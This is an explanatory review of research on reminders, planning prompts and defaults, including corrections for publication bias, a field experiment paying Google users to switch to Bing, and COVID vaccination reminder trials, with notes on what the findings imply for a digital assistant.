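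In *Do planning prompts increase gym attendance?*, Carrera (2018) registered a follow-up trial at a gym with a control group and three kinds of prompt. One group could plan a visit for every day of the next two weeks, and another could plan only one visit. Members of the third group named up to three days in the coming week when they could go, and a computer picked one at random for the plan. Because the day is random, if members come more often on that day than on the other days they named, the difference can be attributed to the plan rather than their routine. Comparing their total visits with the control group's then shows whether they go more often overall or only change when they go.

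*Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019), a conference abstract, reports that 780 members took part in the trial. Neither the abstract nor the registration gives results. The trial was also too small to reliably detect increases in total visits below about 20%, so it could easily miss an effect as large as that of the Swedish emails.

### A plan that comes with a reminder

In most of these trials, people had to remember their plans themselves. The flu-shot letters went out about two and a half weeks before the first clinic, and employees got no second message on the day they had written down. An assistant can put the plan in the calendar and send a notification when the time comes, which combines a planning prompt with a reminder.

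The effects of planning and reminders may overlap, because both help people who would otherwise forget. Suppose half of those who want to do something would remember it unaided, 70% would remember if they made a plan, and 90% would remember if they got a well-timed notification. Planning then adds 20 points on its own but at most 10 on top of the notification. However, the assistant can also learn from the plan when the user expects to be free, and a reminder at that time may work better than one at a time the assistant has guessed. To find out which effect is larger, a trial would need four groups: plan only, reminder only, both, and neither.

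None of the trials above had all four, but the gym trial came close to testing what an assistant would do. Carrera and colleagues offered the planners calendar invitations for the sessions they had chosen, which could trigger automatic reminders. Among members who used an online calendar, the planners still made no more visits than the control group. The researchers couldn't see who had accepted the invitations, so some calendar users may never have received a reminder. (A later megastudy of 54 gym programs combined planning with text reminders, but also with small payments.)

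Reminders that also ask for a plan have helped people pay bills on time. In *If You Are Going to Pay Within the Next 24 Hours*, Mazar, Mochon and Ariely added a question to automated calls about credit card payments, asking customers only how soon they intended to pay. Fewer customers fell behind. Like filing a tax return, paying a card bill is a single task with a due date, though it recurs each month.

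An assistant could also write the plan itself, for example by blocking out Thursday at seven for a run. Chou cites a trial on cutting down drinking in which plans supplied by the researchers worked about as well as those that participants wrote. But Rogers and colleagues cite studies in which planning for several goals at once discouraged people, because it showed them how much they had taken on. Other studies suggest that people with a fixed plan can overlook an earlier chance to act. A user with a run scheduled for Thursday might let a free hour on Tuesday go by, unless the assistant suggests moving the run.

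## Why people keep defaults, and how many do

Unlike a reminder or a planning prompt, a default takes effect when the person doesn't act, and people have several reasons for not acting. A user whose assistant has preselected a supplier of printer paper might keep that supplier because comparing others is a chore, because they didn't look at that part of the order, or because they assume the assistant chose well. They might also have used the supplier for years and feel that leaving would mean giving something up.

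Changing a default can take thought as well as clicks. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) studied a savings account linked to salaries at a large firm in Afghanistan. According to the working paper by Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani, the experiment started some of its 949 employees at a contribution rate of 5% and others at zero. Those who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. The employer would have had to add 50% to employees' contributions to get the same result. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the effect came largely from the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios, and from present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Present bias can lead employees to keep putting off that thinking.

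Inattentive people keep the default without weighing the options, so making it easier or more rewarding to switch has no effect on them.

People can also read a default as advice, taking the preselected option as a sign of what the designer of the choice thinks they should do. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls this "endorsement". It uses "endowment" for people's sense that they already have the preselected option. Other options then look like a trade, and because losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size, people will switch only if an alternative is clearly better.

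The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Reason for keeping the default | If switching gets easier | If people must choose, with nothing preselected | If people distrust whoever set the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Fewer keep it | Effect disappears | No change |
| Inattention | Little change | Effect disappears | Little change, unless distrust makes people check |
| Advice | No change | Effect disappears, unless the question also recommends an option | Effect shrinks or reverses |
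| Loss compared with what one has | Little change | Effect remains if people have become used to the option | Little change |

People usually keep a default for several of these reasons at once. For example, when hospital staff told patients "You will be tested unless you decline", patients may have taken this as medical advice as well as a rule about what would happen if they said nothing.

Of the four reasons, only advice readily explains why a default would backfire. Removing the effort, inattention or sense of loss can reduce a default's effect to zero, but a customer who suspects a seller's motives may avoid whatever the seller has preselected. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person who set them. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite another, on purchases such as computers and vacation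 packages, in which defaults had the opposite of their usual effect on skeptical consumers.

### A large average with a wide spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. In each comparison, one group got an option unless they opted out, and the other got it only if they opted in. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points, almost exactly the gain in the HIV-test trial. The usual statistical checks gave no sign that publication bias had inflated the average, but these checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

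The effects of defaults vary a great deal. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, two were negative and statistically significant, and ten were not statistically significant. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. Most of it is between studies in the same article, so even a single research team, presumably using similar methods, often got very different results. The large total sample also makes the results look more precise than they are, because more than half of the participants came from one trial with customers of a German energy supplier.

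Defaults affected consumer choices more and environmental choices less, perhaps because people hold weaker preferences about products. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how far each study's design involved endorsement, ease and endowment. Defaults that looked more like a recommendation (endorsement) had larger effects, with d rising by 0.32 for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Defaults that people were likely to see as the status quo (endowment) also had larger effects, with d rising by 0.31 per point, though this result weakened in a stricter analysis. Ease made no detectable difference.

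The result for ease is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because opting out wasn't especially hard in most of the studies. Governments sometimes make it hard. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a checkbox when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarized statement. The pooled studies don't include differences in effort that large. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking, and they agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease. Even with all these factors in the model, about 92% of the variation reflected unexplained differences between studies, so the average isn't a reliable guide to the effect of a new default.

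The average also compares two opposite defaults, and the gain over simply asking can be much smaller, as it was in the HIV-test trial. White and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose. Making donation the default gained 40 percentage points over the opposite default, but only 3 over a neutral question. The gain over a neutral question is often the relevant figure for an assistant that could just as easily ask which supplier its user wants.

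### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues suspected that decision time explains some of the variation. They ran four online experiments in which participants earned an extra $0.10 and then decided whether to donate it to charity. In two of the four, the donation was imaginary. The default was either to donate or to keep the money.

In the first experiment, with 122 participants, the default made no overall difference: 50% donated when donation was the default and 48% when it was not. But it seemed to matter for people who answered in less than 1.6 seconds, and those who took more than 3.9 seconds were less likely to donate when donation was the default. Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so the later experiments randomly assigned participants to answer within two seconds or take as long as they liked.

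White and colleagues pooled all their experiments, including pilot studies, which had 2,359 participants in total. When participants had two seconds to decide, making donation the default raised the share who donated from 33% to 78%. When they had unlimited time, it raised the share from 51% to 61%.

The researchers describe the default's advantage when people have more time as trivial or nonexistent, because it was not statistically significant in any single experiment. Most of those experiments were too small to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, which is about the effect the dentist's postcard had. The largest, however, had 637 participants and found a difference of only two points (66% against 64%). The experiments show that the default's effect shrinks a lot when people have more time, but not that it disappears.

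Part of the 45-point effect under the time limit probably arose because participants who hadn't answered when the page moved on were left with the default. In one experiment, people with a two-second limit took 2.0 seconds on average, so many of them probably ran out of time. That would also help explain why the default had a larger effect on people who didn't know about the limit (65 points) than on people who did (46 points). White and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the limit corrected for the default's influence, but these people may also just have been ready to click in time.

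Beyond the first few seconds, extra time seems to matter less. In an earlier experiment on light bulbs, the default had a similar effect whether people took about 20 seconds or about a minute. Defaults also have large effects on retirement savings, where employees have weeks to decide. Time pressure therefore strengthens defaults, but they can work without it. An assistant that asks users to confirm an order just as they are leaving for work comes close to the two-second condition.

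### Paying Google users to try Bing

A field experiment on search engines comes closest to separating the reasons why people keep a default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited Americans who used a desktop or laptop computer, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned the Google users to different groups:

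| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Forced choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default, then guided them through setting it | 2.5% |
| Two weeks of Bing, then a forced choice | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose again | 22% |
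| Two days of Bing, then nothing | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no further instructions | About 40% |

The forced choice moved only 1.2% of Google users to Bing. If many of them had wanted Bing but lacked the energy to change a setting, far more should have switched once the researchers walked them through it. Among people who already used Bing, often because it came with their browser, the forced choice moved 14% to Google. That group had only 32 members, but the direction makes sense, because asking people to choose changes little when the default already matches what they think they want.

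In the group offered $10 to use Bing for two days, 81% accepted. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. They had just learned how to change the setting, and nothing prevented them from changing it back.

Allcott and colleagues later asked some of those who had stayed with Bing why they had done so. 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said that they wanted to keep using Bing. Some people's preferences had changed. In the group with two weeks of Bing, a third of those who had switched kept it even when they had to make a fresh choice without payment. When asked why, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% that they had become used to it (they could give more than one reason). Similarly, employees in Afghanistan whom the firm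 had enrolled by default were more likely to actively choose to save after the study ended.

### How many were stuck?

Allcott and colleagues use a model to estimate how many people stayed because they preferred Bing and how many because they never reconsidered. In the model, some people are permanently inattentive and keep whatever search engine is set. The rest reconsider from time to time, with an 82% chance of doing so in any two weeks, and then pick the one they prefer. Let s be the share of people who switched to Bing at the start, p the share who would choose Bing after trying it, and φ the share who never reconsider. If switching costs nothing, then

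long-run share on Bing = p + φ × (s − p).

Everyone who prefers Bing stays. Those who switched but prefer Google stay only if they never reconsider. Among users of the Chrome browser, who made up almost the whole sample, about 77% were on Bing right after the offer and about 21% chose it after two weeks' experience. The model's estimate of φ is 34%, which gives

0.21 + 0.34 × (0.77 − 0.21) = 0.21 + 0.19 = 0.40.

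So about half of those who stayed preferred Bing, and about half preferred Google but hadn't switched back. The 40% total doesn't test the model, because Allcott and colleagues used the experiment's long-run share to estimate φ. The even split is better evidence because it roughly matches what people said in the exit survey, which didn't go into the estimate. The 34% figure is still uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 41%.

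The model's estimated switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks, which suggests that effort hardly matters here. But effort and inattention are hard to tell apart in the data. A person who remembers that they prefer Google but never gets around to changing the setting looks the same as a person who has forgotten, and the exit survey's 42% includes both. For an assistant, the low switching cost means that a "change supplier" button may do little to weaken a default if users don't stop to think about the supplier.

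Defaults can also have more effect when people don't care much about the choice. Although 61% of users rated Google "a lot better" than Bing, an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% for two weeks. An offer of $25 raised it to 74%, leaving about a quarter of searches with Google.

### A paid switch and a silent one

The 46% who were still on Bing after two months are a share of those who switched. Multiplying by the share who accepted the offer gives the effect per person assigned:

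0.81 × 0.46 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

Allcott and colleagues measured a share close to this directly across the whole group, about 40% from the fourth week on. Bing's share in the control group was about 1%, so the offer led somewhat more than a third of the people who received it to use Bing.

An assistant would be more likely to change a default without asking or paying anyone, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would keep such a default. Those who took the $10 knew about the change, had agreed to it and had made it themselves, which should have made it easier for them to switch back than if someone had changed the setting silently. They also had to make at least 90% of their searches on Bing for two days to earn the money, so they tried it for longer than an annoyed user would.

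The offer also let people decline, and the 19% who did probably included many with a strong preference for Google. A silent change would have reached them too, and many would presumably have switched back at once. Others might have distrusted a change they hadn't asked for. These differences have opposite effects, so 37% is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a silent default.

Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that making Bing the default in all desktop browsers would reduce Google's share by 39 percentage points, from 89% to 50%. This assumes that people would ignore a silent default as often as they ignored one they had accepted for money. The model also predicts an average loss to users worth $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

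A different policy would make Bing the default for two weeks and then require users to choose. In the model, this lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves users about as well off as before. Similarly, an assistant could try a new paper supplier for a couple of orders and then ask the user which one to keep. The trial would still influence the user, but mainly by letting them experience the alternative.

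The experiment covered only desktop searches, and its participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall. People who take online surveys for money may also respond more strongly than others to a $10 offer.

### Telling people about the default

If defaults depend on people not noticing them, an assistant could weaken its influence by saying what it has preselected. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges tend to "work best in the dark". *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications that tested this idea by telling some participants about the nudge. About 88% of the 117 effects it pooled were for defaults.

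People followed disclosed nudges slightly more often than hidden ones, with an average difference of g = 0.12 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.23. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.) Disclosure had no detectable effect on how people felt about the nudge or its source.

The small advantage for disclosed nudges may not be real. Two methods of correcting for bias put it slightly below zero, while a third put it at 0.40. In studies that also had a group without any nudge, Bruns and colleagues found no difference between disclosed and hidden nudges. In some studies, the message asked participants to help the researchers, so those participants may have been responding to the request.

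Nearly all of this evidence comes from online or laboratory studies, mostly with small or imaginary stakes. Only two effects come from field experiments, both about food. They averaged 0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12.

The mechanisms help explain why disclosure makes so little difference. A user who doesn't look at the supplier field may not read a notice beside it either, and a notice doesn't make comparing suppliers any easier. If the user treats the default as advice, a notice saying that the assistant recommends this supplier may even make the advice clearer. But a notice that the supplier pays to be preselected gives the user a reason to distrust the advice. Bruns and colleagues did not estimate the effects of different kinds of disclosure separately, so their average can't show how much that kind of notice would weaken a default.

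## How much of the published effect survives correction

Most estimates of the average effect of reminders, planning prompts and defaults come from published studies, which are not a fair sample of the studies researchers run. A trial where a letter raised vaccination rates is easier to publish than one where the letter did nothing, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write up a trial that found no effect. This publication bias inflates the averages, especially when trials are small.

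Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials of a reminder that always raises the share of people who act by 1 percentage point, from 15% to 16%. With 500 people in each group, chance gives each trial's estimate a standard error of about 2.26 points. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, to count as statistically significant. About 65 trials will get there by luck, with an average estimate of 5.4 points, and the other 935 will average 0.7 points. If journals publish all 65 but only a tenth of the others, the published average is

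(65 × 5.4 + 94 × 0.7) ÷ (65 + 94) ≈ 2.6 points,

or more than twice the true effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. Half of the trials are then significant without needing much luck, and the same publishing habits produce an average of 1.3 points. Small trials also do little harm if journals publish everything, because the lucky and unlucky estimates cancel out.

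### Two government units with complete records

DellaVigna and Linos compared trials published in journals with trials run by two organizations. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with American federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team works mainly with cities. Both kept a report on every trial they ran from 2015 to July 2019, whatever the result, and 87% of those trials had never appeared in a paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept only the trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, and applied the same rules to journal trials from two earlier meta-analyses.

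| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that a typical trial had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.3 pp | 0.8 pp |
| Acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |

The units' letters and emails typically combined simpler wording, personalization, reminders, planning prompts and comparisons with other people, so the 1.4 pp average does not isolate the effect of reminders.

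The journal results show clear signs of selection. More than four times as many journal trials had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it, while the units' results showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without any significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published. Correcting for this selection lowers the journal average to 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9.

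In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos attributed the entire gap between journal and government trials to publication bias. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of it to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, journal trials more often involved talking to people in person. The people in the journal trials may also have been more motivated, and the outcomes narrower. Academic skill doesn't seem to explain the gap, since federal trials with direct academic involvement gained 1.0 pp, while the Behavioural Insights Team's trials gained 1.7 pp without any.

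Some of the gap came from bad data. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a 2022 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson checked the largest effects in the journal sample. The top three came from a Swedish supermarket where someone dressed as an employee told shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other bananas apparently raised the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the control group was the previous week's sales, so the study wasn't a randomized trial. Another large effect combined a nudge in school cafeterias with the arrival of a professional chef. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the 37 largest effects and, after dropping the faulty studies, put the journal average at 6.4 pp. This closed nearly a third of the original gap, although 6.4 is still more than four times 1.4.

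Most experts overestimated the effect found in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the units' average effect, and the median forecast was 4 pp. The median among people who work on nudges professionally was 1.95 pp, which was much closer to the actual result.

None of this shows how much to shrink the effects of defaults. The units could rarely change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. Dividing the 27 pp average for defaults by six, because government messages did about a sixth as well as journal nudges, would have no basis in this evidence. (Simonsohn and colleagues did find one opt-out comparison among the journal trials, for a carbon fee on economists' flights, but its effect was only 5 pp.)

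### From 0.43 to almost nothing

Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch checked for publication bias in their 2022 meta-analysis, which produced the average of d = 0.43. They estimated that the average would fall to 0.31 if the bias were moderate and to 0.08 if it were severe. They argued that the evidence only partly supported severe bias, and kept 0.43 as their main result.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that combines two kinds of correction. Selection models estimate how much more often journals publish significant results, and use that to estimate what the full set of results would look like. Small-study models check whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, and extrapolate to a study with no sampling error. The method gives the most weight to the models that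 best predict the data.

The corrected average effect was 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. Using only the most precise estimate from each study raised it to 0.11. For "assistance", the category that includes reminders, the average fell from 0.22 to 0.01, with moderate evidence that the true average is zero. For "structure", which includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but that estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from 0 to 0.43, and the data favor neither an effect nor its absence. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08, though they name defaults as an exception to the claim in their title.

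These effects are almost the same size as those in the government trials, although the results sound much worse for nudges. If 17.2% of people act without a nudge, a d of 0.04 raises that share by about 1 percentage point. The government average of 1.4 percentage points corresponds to a d of 0.05. An effect that small is easy to distinguish from zero among 23 million people, but not in a set of small, selectively published studies. Maier and colleagues' overall result was undecided because the data were about equally likely with and without an average effect. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they wrote that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title.

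### Can the corrections overshoot?

Corrections rely on assumptions about unpublished studies. Replication Index objects that the reanalyses assume true effects follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects are positive. A bell curve centered near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models imply that researchers found many negative effects and left them unpublished. But the data would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most had tiny benefits and a small number worked very well.

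Replication Index uses another method, without that assumption, and estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results (interval 0.14 to 0.60). This average applies only to results that went the right way, and someone designing a new reminder doesn't know in advance whether it will work. DellaVigna and Linos also found the normal distribution too restrictive, but when they replaced it with a more flexible one, their correction still removed more than half of the journal average.

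*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) adds another distortion to the model: p-hacking. Researchers who narrowly miss significance can sometimes reach it by dropping an outlier or redefining a variable. This makes individual papers less trustworthy, but it can also bring the published average closer to the truth, because it adds modest estimates to a literature that would otherwise contain mostly large ones inflated by chance.

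After allowing for both distortions in the Mertens data, Cai and colleagues estimate a true average of 0.17. They also estimate that results that aren't both significant and positive get published at 8.3% of the rate of those that are, close to DellaVigna and Linos's one in ten. The standard error is 0.13, so the true average could be anywhere from about −0.08 to just under 0.43. That range includes zero and barely excludes the original estimate. This model also assumes a normal distribution.

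The evidence is weakest for results that only just reached significance. Replication Index estimates that about 6% of the significant positive results are false positives, though the figure could be as high as 25%. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025), which uses the same studies, puts the share at around 32% for results close to the threshold.

### Averaging bedtime texts and vegetarian lunches

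In an earlier post, *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson reject both the original average and the corrected ones because these averages combine interventions that have little in common. They looked up the studies behind the average for reminders, which was d = 0.29. The smallest effect came from a study of Danish students that labeled a vegetarian lunch "dish of the day". Four of 37 students chose the lunch when it had the label, compared with 7 of 47 when it didn't, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned individual students.

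The largest effect came from a trial of text messages to teenagers about their bedtime. The texts had no detectable effect on sleep across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, an effect of 1.18. Averaging the effects of the lunch label and the bedtime texts doesn't help predict the effect of a message about a tax form.

The food studies have the same problem. Their largest effect, a d of 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when staff served them larger portions. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that it didn't involve a nudge.

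Maier and colleagues agree that a meta-analysis ideally shouldn't pool such different interventions, but note that they took the collection as they found it. They still see two uses for the average. It estimates what to expect from a nudge picked at random from the literature, which might help a government decide whether to invest in nudges generally. It also helps to discount surprising results from tiny studies. Bayesian Spectacles shows that combining the bedtime result with the corrected average for assistance nudges reduces it from 1.18 to 0.07. This adjustment depends on the comparison group, so if bedtime texts work much better than most other nudges in the category, 0.07 is too low.

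Some nudges can still work even if the average effect is close to zero. After correction, Maier and colleagues still find wide variation, and estimate that 21.5% of the effects in the academic studies are larger than 0.3. However, in a later review, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that neither researchers nor practitioners can reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, fail or backfire. The practitioners whose predictions came close to the government units' average had an easier task, because they didn't have to predict which letters would succeed.

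### Pooling the meta-analyses

*Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a more recent synthesis that pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27. It was 0.29 after one set of corrections for publication bias, but fell to 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects. The researchers who did the synthesis warn that such corrections can go too far. But the 0.29 isn't very reassuring either, because pooling inflated averages doesn't remove the inflation, and only three of the 14 meta-analyses were preregistered.

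A still broader synthesis by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues covers 269 meta-analyses and 6,327 randomized trials on health, finance and sustainability. It includes nudges, incentives and "boosts", which try to build people's skills. According to the abstract in New Economics Papers (2025), a digest of working papers, the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.08, which is strong evidence that the average is above zero. If 17.2% of people would act anyway, 0.063 means a gain of about 1.7 percentage points, though some of that may come from the incentives.

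In climate research, the estimated effect can depend heavily on the choice of correction. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of information, appeals, nudges and other measures without payments. The average effect was d = 0.093 in the intended direction before correction and 0.000 after it. The data were 63.5 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not.

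Nearly all the weight in that analysis went to a small-study model. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average was 0.064 and the data no longer favored either side. The uncorrected average does fall sharply as studies grow, from 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people or households per group to 0.137 in those with 100 to 500 and 0.028 in larger ones. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in what the studies did. A team that visits 80 homes can do more in each than one that mails letters to 8,000, and a small-study model can't separate that advantage from bias. DellaVigna and Linos raise the same possibility about nudges delivered in person.

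Only 11 of the climate estimates were for nudges specifically. After correction, their average fell from 0.352 to 0.169, with an interval from 0 to 0.452, which is consistent with both a useful effect and no effect.

### Best estimates for each channel

Because the corrections disagree, the best guide to a channel's effect at scale is a large trial that researchers would have reported whatever the result. Several such trials have tested reminders. Fewer have tested planning prompts, and these usually compare messages that differ in more than the prompt.

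Defaults have no complete record like the one for the government units. Their published averages are high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found 0.68, and *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives 0.58, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The corrected figure of 0.12 covers every nudge that changes the structure of a decision, so it isn't an estimate for defaults alone. Publication bias could even make the published averages for defaults too low. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson suggest that researchers may not bother to test defaults whose large effects seem obvious.

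| Channel | Published average | After correction | Best estimate at scale | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | d = 0.29 | d = 0.01 for all assistance nudges | 1.05 pp for pharmacy texts, 0.05 pp for bank emails | Good for mass messages, poor for tasks people have set themselves |
| Planning prompts | d = 0.36 across all outcomes | d = 0.15 | 0.9 pp for voters assigned to a planning call | Weak: a call without the planning questions gained 0.5 pp, and gym members gained nothing |
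| Defaults | d = 0.68, or 27 pp for yes-or-no outcomes | None for defaults alone; d = 0.12 for all structure nudges | None from a complete record; 27.9 pp over opt-in and 14.6 pp over active choice in the HIV-test trial | Good evidence that many defaults have large effects, poor evidence on the size of any new one |
| Mixed messages, without defaults | 8.7 pp, or 6.4 pp without faulty studies | 3.2 pp, before removal of the faulty studies | 1.4 pp in government trials | Good for letters and emails about public services |

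## Who is moved, and whether the behavior is new

A letter that raises the share of people who act by 1.4 percentage points may make everyone slightly more likely to act, or it may have a large effect on a few people and none on the rest. The average effect doesn't show which happened, or whether the behavior is new or has only moved from another time or place. Someone who gets a flu shot after a reminder might otherwise have gotten one a week later or at another clinic, which economists call substitution. The net effect of a reminder is the change in total behavior, which excludes these shifts.

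### Extra vaccinations that weren't all new

*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured substitution in two trials of COVID-19 vaccination reminders. The trials ran from February to April 2021 at UCLA Health, a large California healthcare provider that had just invited the patients to get their first dose there. The first trial included 187,134 patients. On the next weekday after the invitation, a randomly chosen group got a text with a link for booking an appointment at UCLA, while a holdout group got no text. A follow-up trial tested another reminder about a week later on 149,720 patients who had still not booked. The researchers could also count doses that patients got elsewhere in California, using the state's immunization registry.

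| Outcome in the first trial | Without the reminder | Gain from the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Booked at UCLA within six days | – | 4.4 pp |
| Booked at UCLA within four weeks | – | 3.0 pp |
| Vaccinated at UCLA within four weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 pp |
| Vaccinated at UCLA within eight weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 pp |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within four weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 pp |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within eight weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 pp (could be chance) |

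For every 1,000 patients who got the text, UCLA vaccinated 28 more within four weeks, but California as a whole vaccinated only 10 more. The other 18 would have gone somewhere else in the state during the same month. By eight weeks the statewide gain had fallen to 5, because some patients in the holdout group had caught up. Less than a fifth of UCLA's gain was then new behavior. (The paper's introduction gives the eight-week figure as 0.05 pp. That looks like a misprint, since the results section gives 0.5 and describes the four-week gain as shrinking by half.)

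The eight-week result is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.08 implies a range of roughly −0.1 to 1.1 points, so on its own it is consistent with either no lasting gain or the full four-week gain. The evidence that patients switched clinics is much stronger than the evidence that they only went earlier.

How much substitution occurs depends on where people would have gone otherwise. Saccardo and colleagues found no sign of substitution in a later UCLA trial of booster reminders with 314,824 patients. UCLA had no appointments available and sent patients to the CVS pharmacy chain, which already gave most of the boosters, so the reminders could redirect few people. The letters about free flu shots at work also caused little substitution.

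This matters for the pharmacy megastudy, which counted only boosters given at CVS. The net effect was the full 1.05 points if nobody switched to CVS because of the texts, but less than 0.4 if people switched as often as in the first UCLA trial.

Few trials allow this check. Saccardo and colleagues collected 123 trials of nudges, with 245 comparisons and over 20 million people. Of the 65 trials run by academics, only three measured their main outcome over more than one period or range of places. Trials that could have missed people acting through another channel found effects 4.1 points larger on average, and trials that stopped counting within a week found effects 6.9 points larger. The trials differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it agrees with the UCLA results, and it may explain part of the gap between academic and government trials that publication bias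 does not explain.

### Who responds to a reminder

Saccardo and colleagues also asked whether nudges work better on people with more "baseline motivation", meaning a stronger intention to act before the nudge arrives. They had no direct measure of intentions, so they used the share of the control group who acted. Across the 123 trials, effects grew as this share rose to about 30%, then shrank. Effects may be smaller at low shares because many people don't want to act, and they shrink at high shares because most people act without a nudge.

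The UCLA trials fit the rising part of this pattern. UCLA enrolled patients in batches, and the reminder had a larger effect in batches where more of the holdout group got vaccinated. It also had a larger effect on patients who had recently had a flu shot, and little or no effect on those in counties that voted Republican in 2020. The follow-up reminder, which went to patients who had not acted on an earlier invitation, raised vaccinations by 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the first reminder.

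Differences in motivation might also explain why similar texts had no detectable effect in a large Rhode Island trial by Rabb and colleagues. That trial took place one to two months after all adults there could get the vaccine. Only 2% of its holdout group got a first dose during the study, compared with about 30% in California.

Some of this may be arithmetic. Within four weeks, the first UCLA reminder raised the statewide vaccination rate from 30.2% to 31.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. If the Rhode Island texts had multiplied the odds by the same amount, they would have raised a rate of 2% by just 0.1 points, too little for most trials to detect. The reminders would have been equally strong in both places, but fewer people in Rhode Island would have been close to acting. Either way, a campaign aimed at reluctant people moves few of them. But small gains in percentage points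 don't show that reminders lose their force on such people. (A constant effect on the odds would produce the largest gains at a rate near 50%, not 30%, so arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation.)

The measures of motivation are also rough. UCLA sent invitations according to its supply of vaccine and appointments, so a low rate in one batch may mean that patients couldn't find a convenient slot. Los Angeles County and most of its neighbors voted Democratic in 2020, and many patients in Republican-leaning counties probably lived too far from a UCLA clinic for a booking link to be much use, whatever they thought of vaccines. In a revised version of the paper, Saccardo and colleagues refer to baseline "propensity" instead of motivation, which is closer to what they measured.

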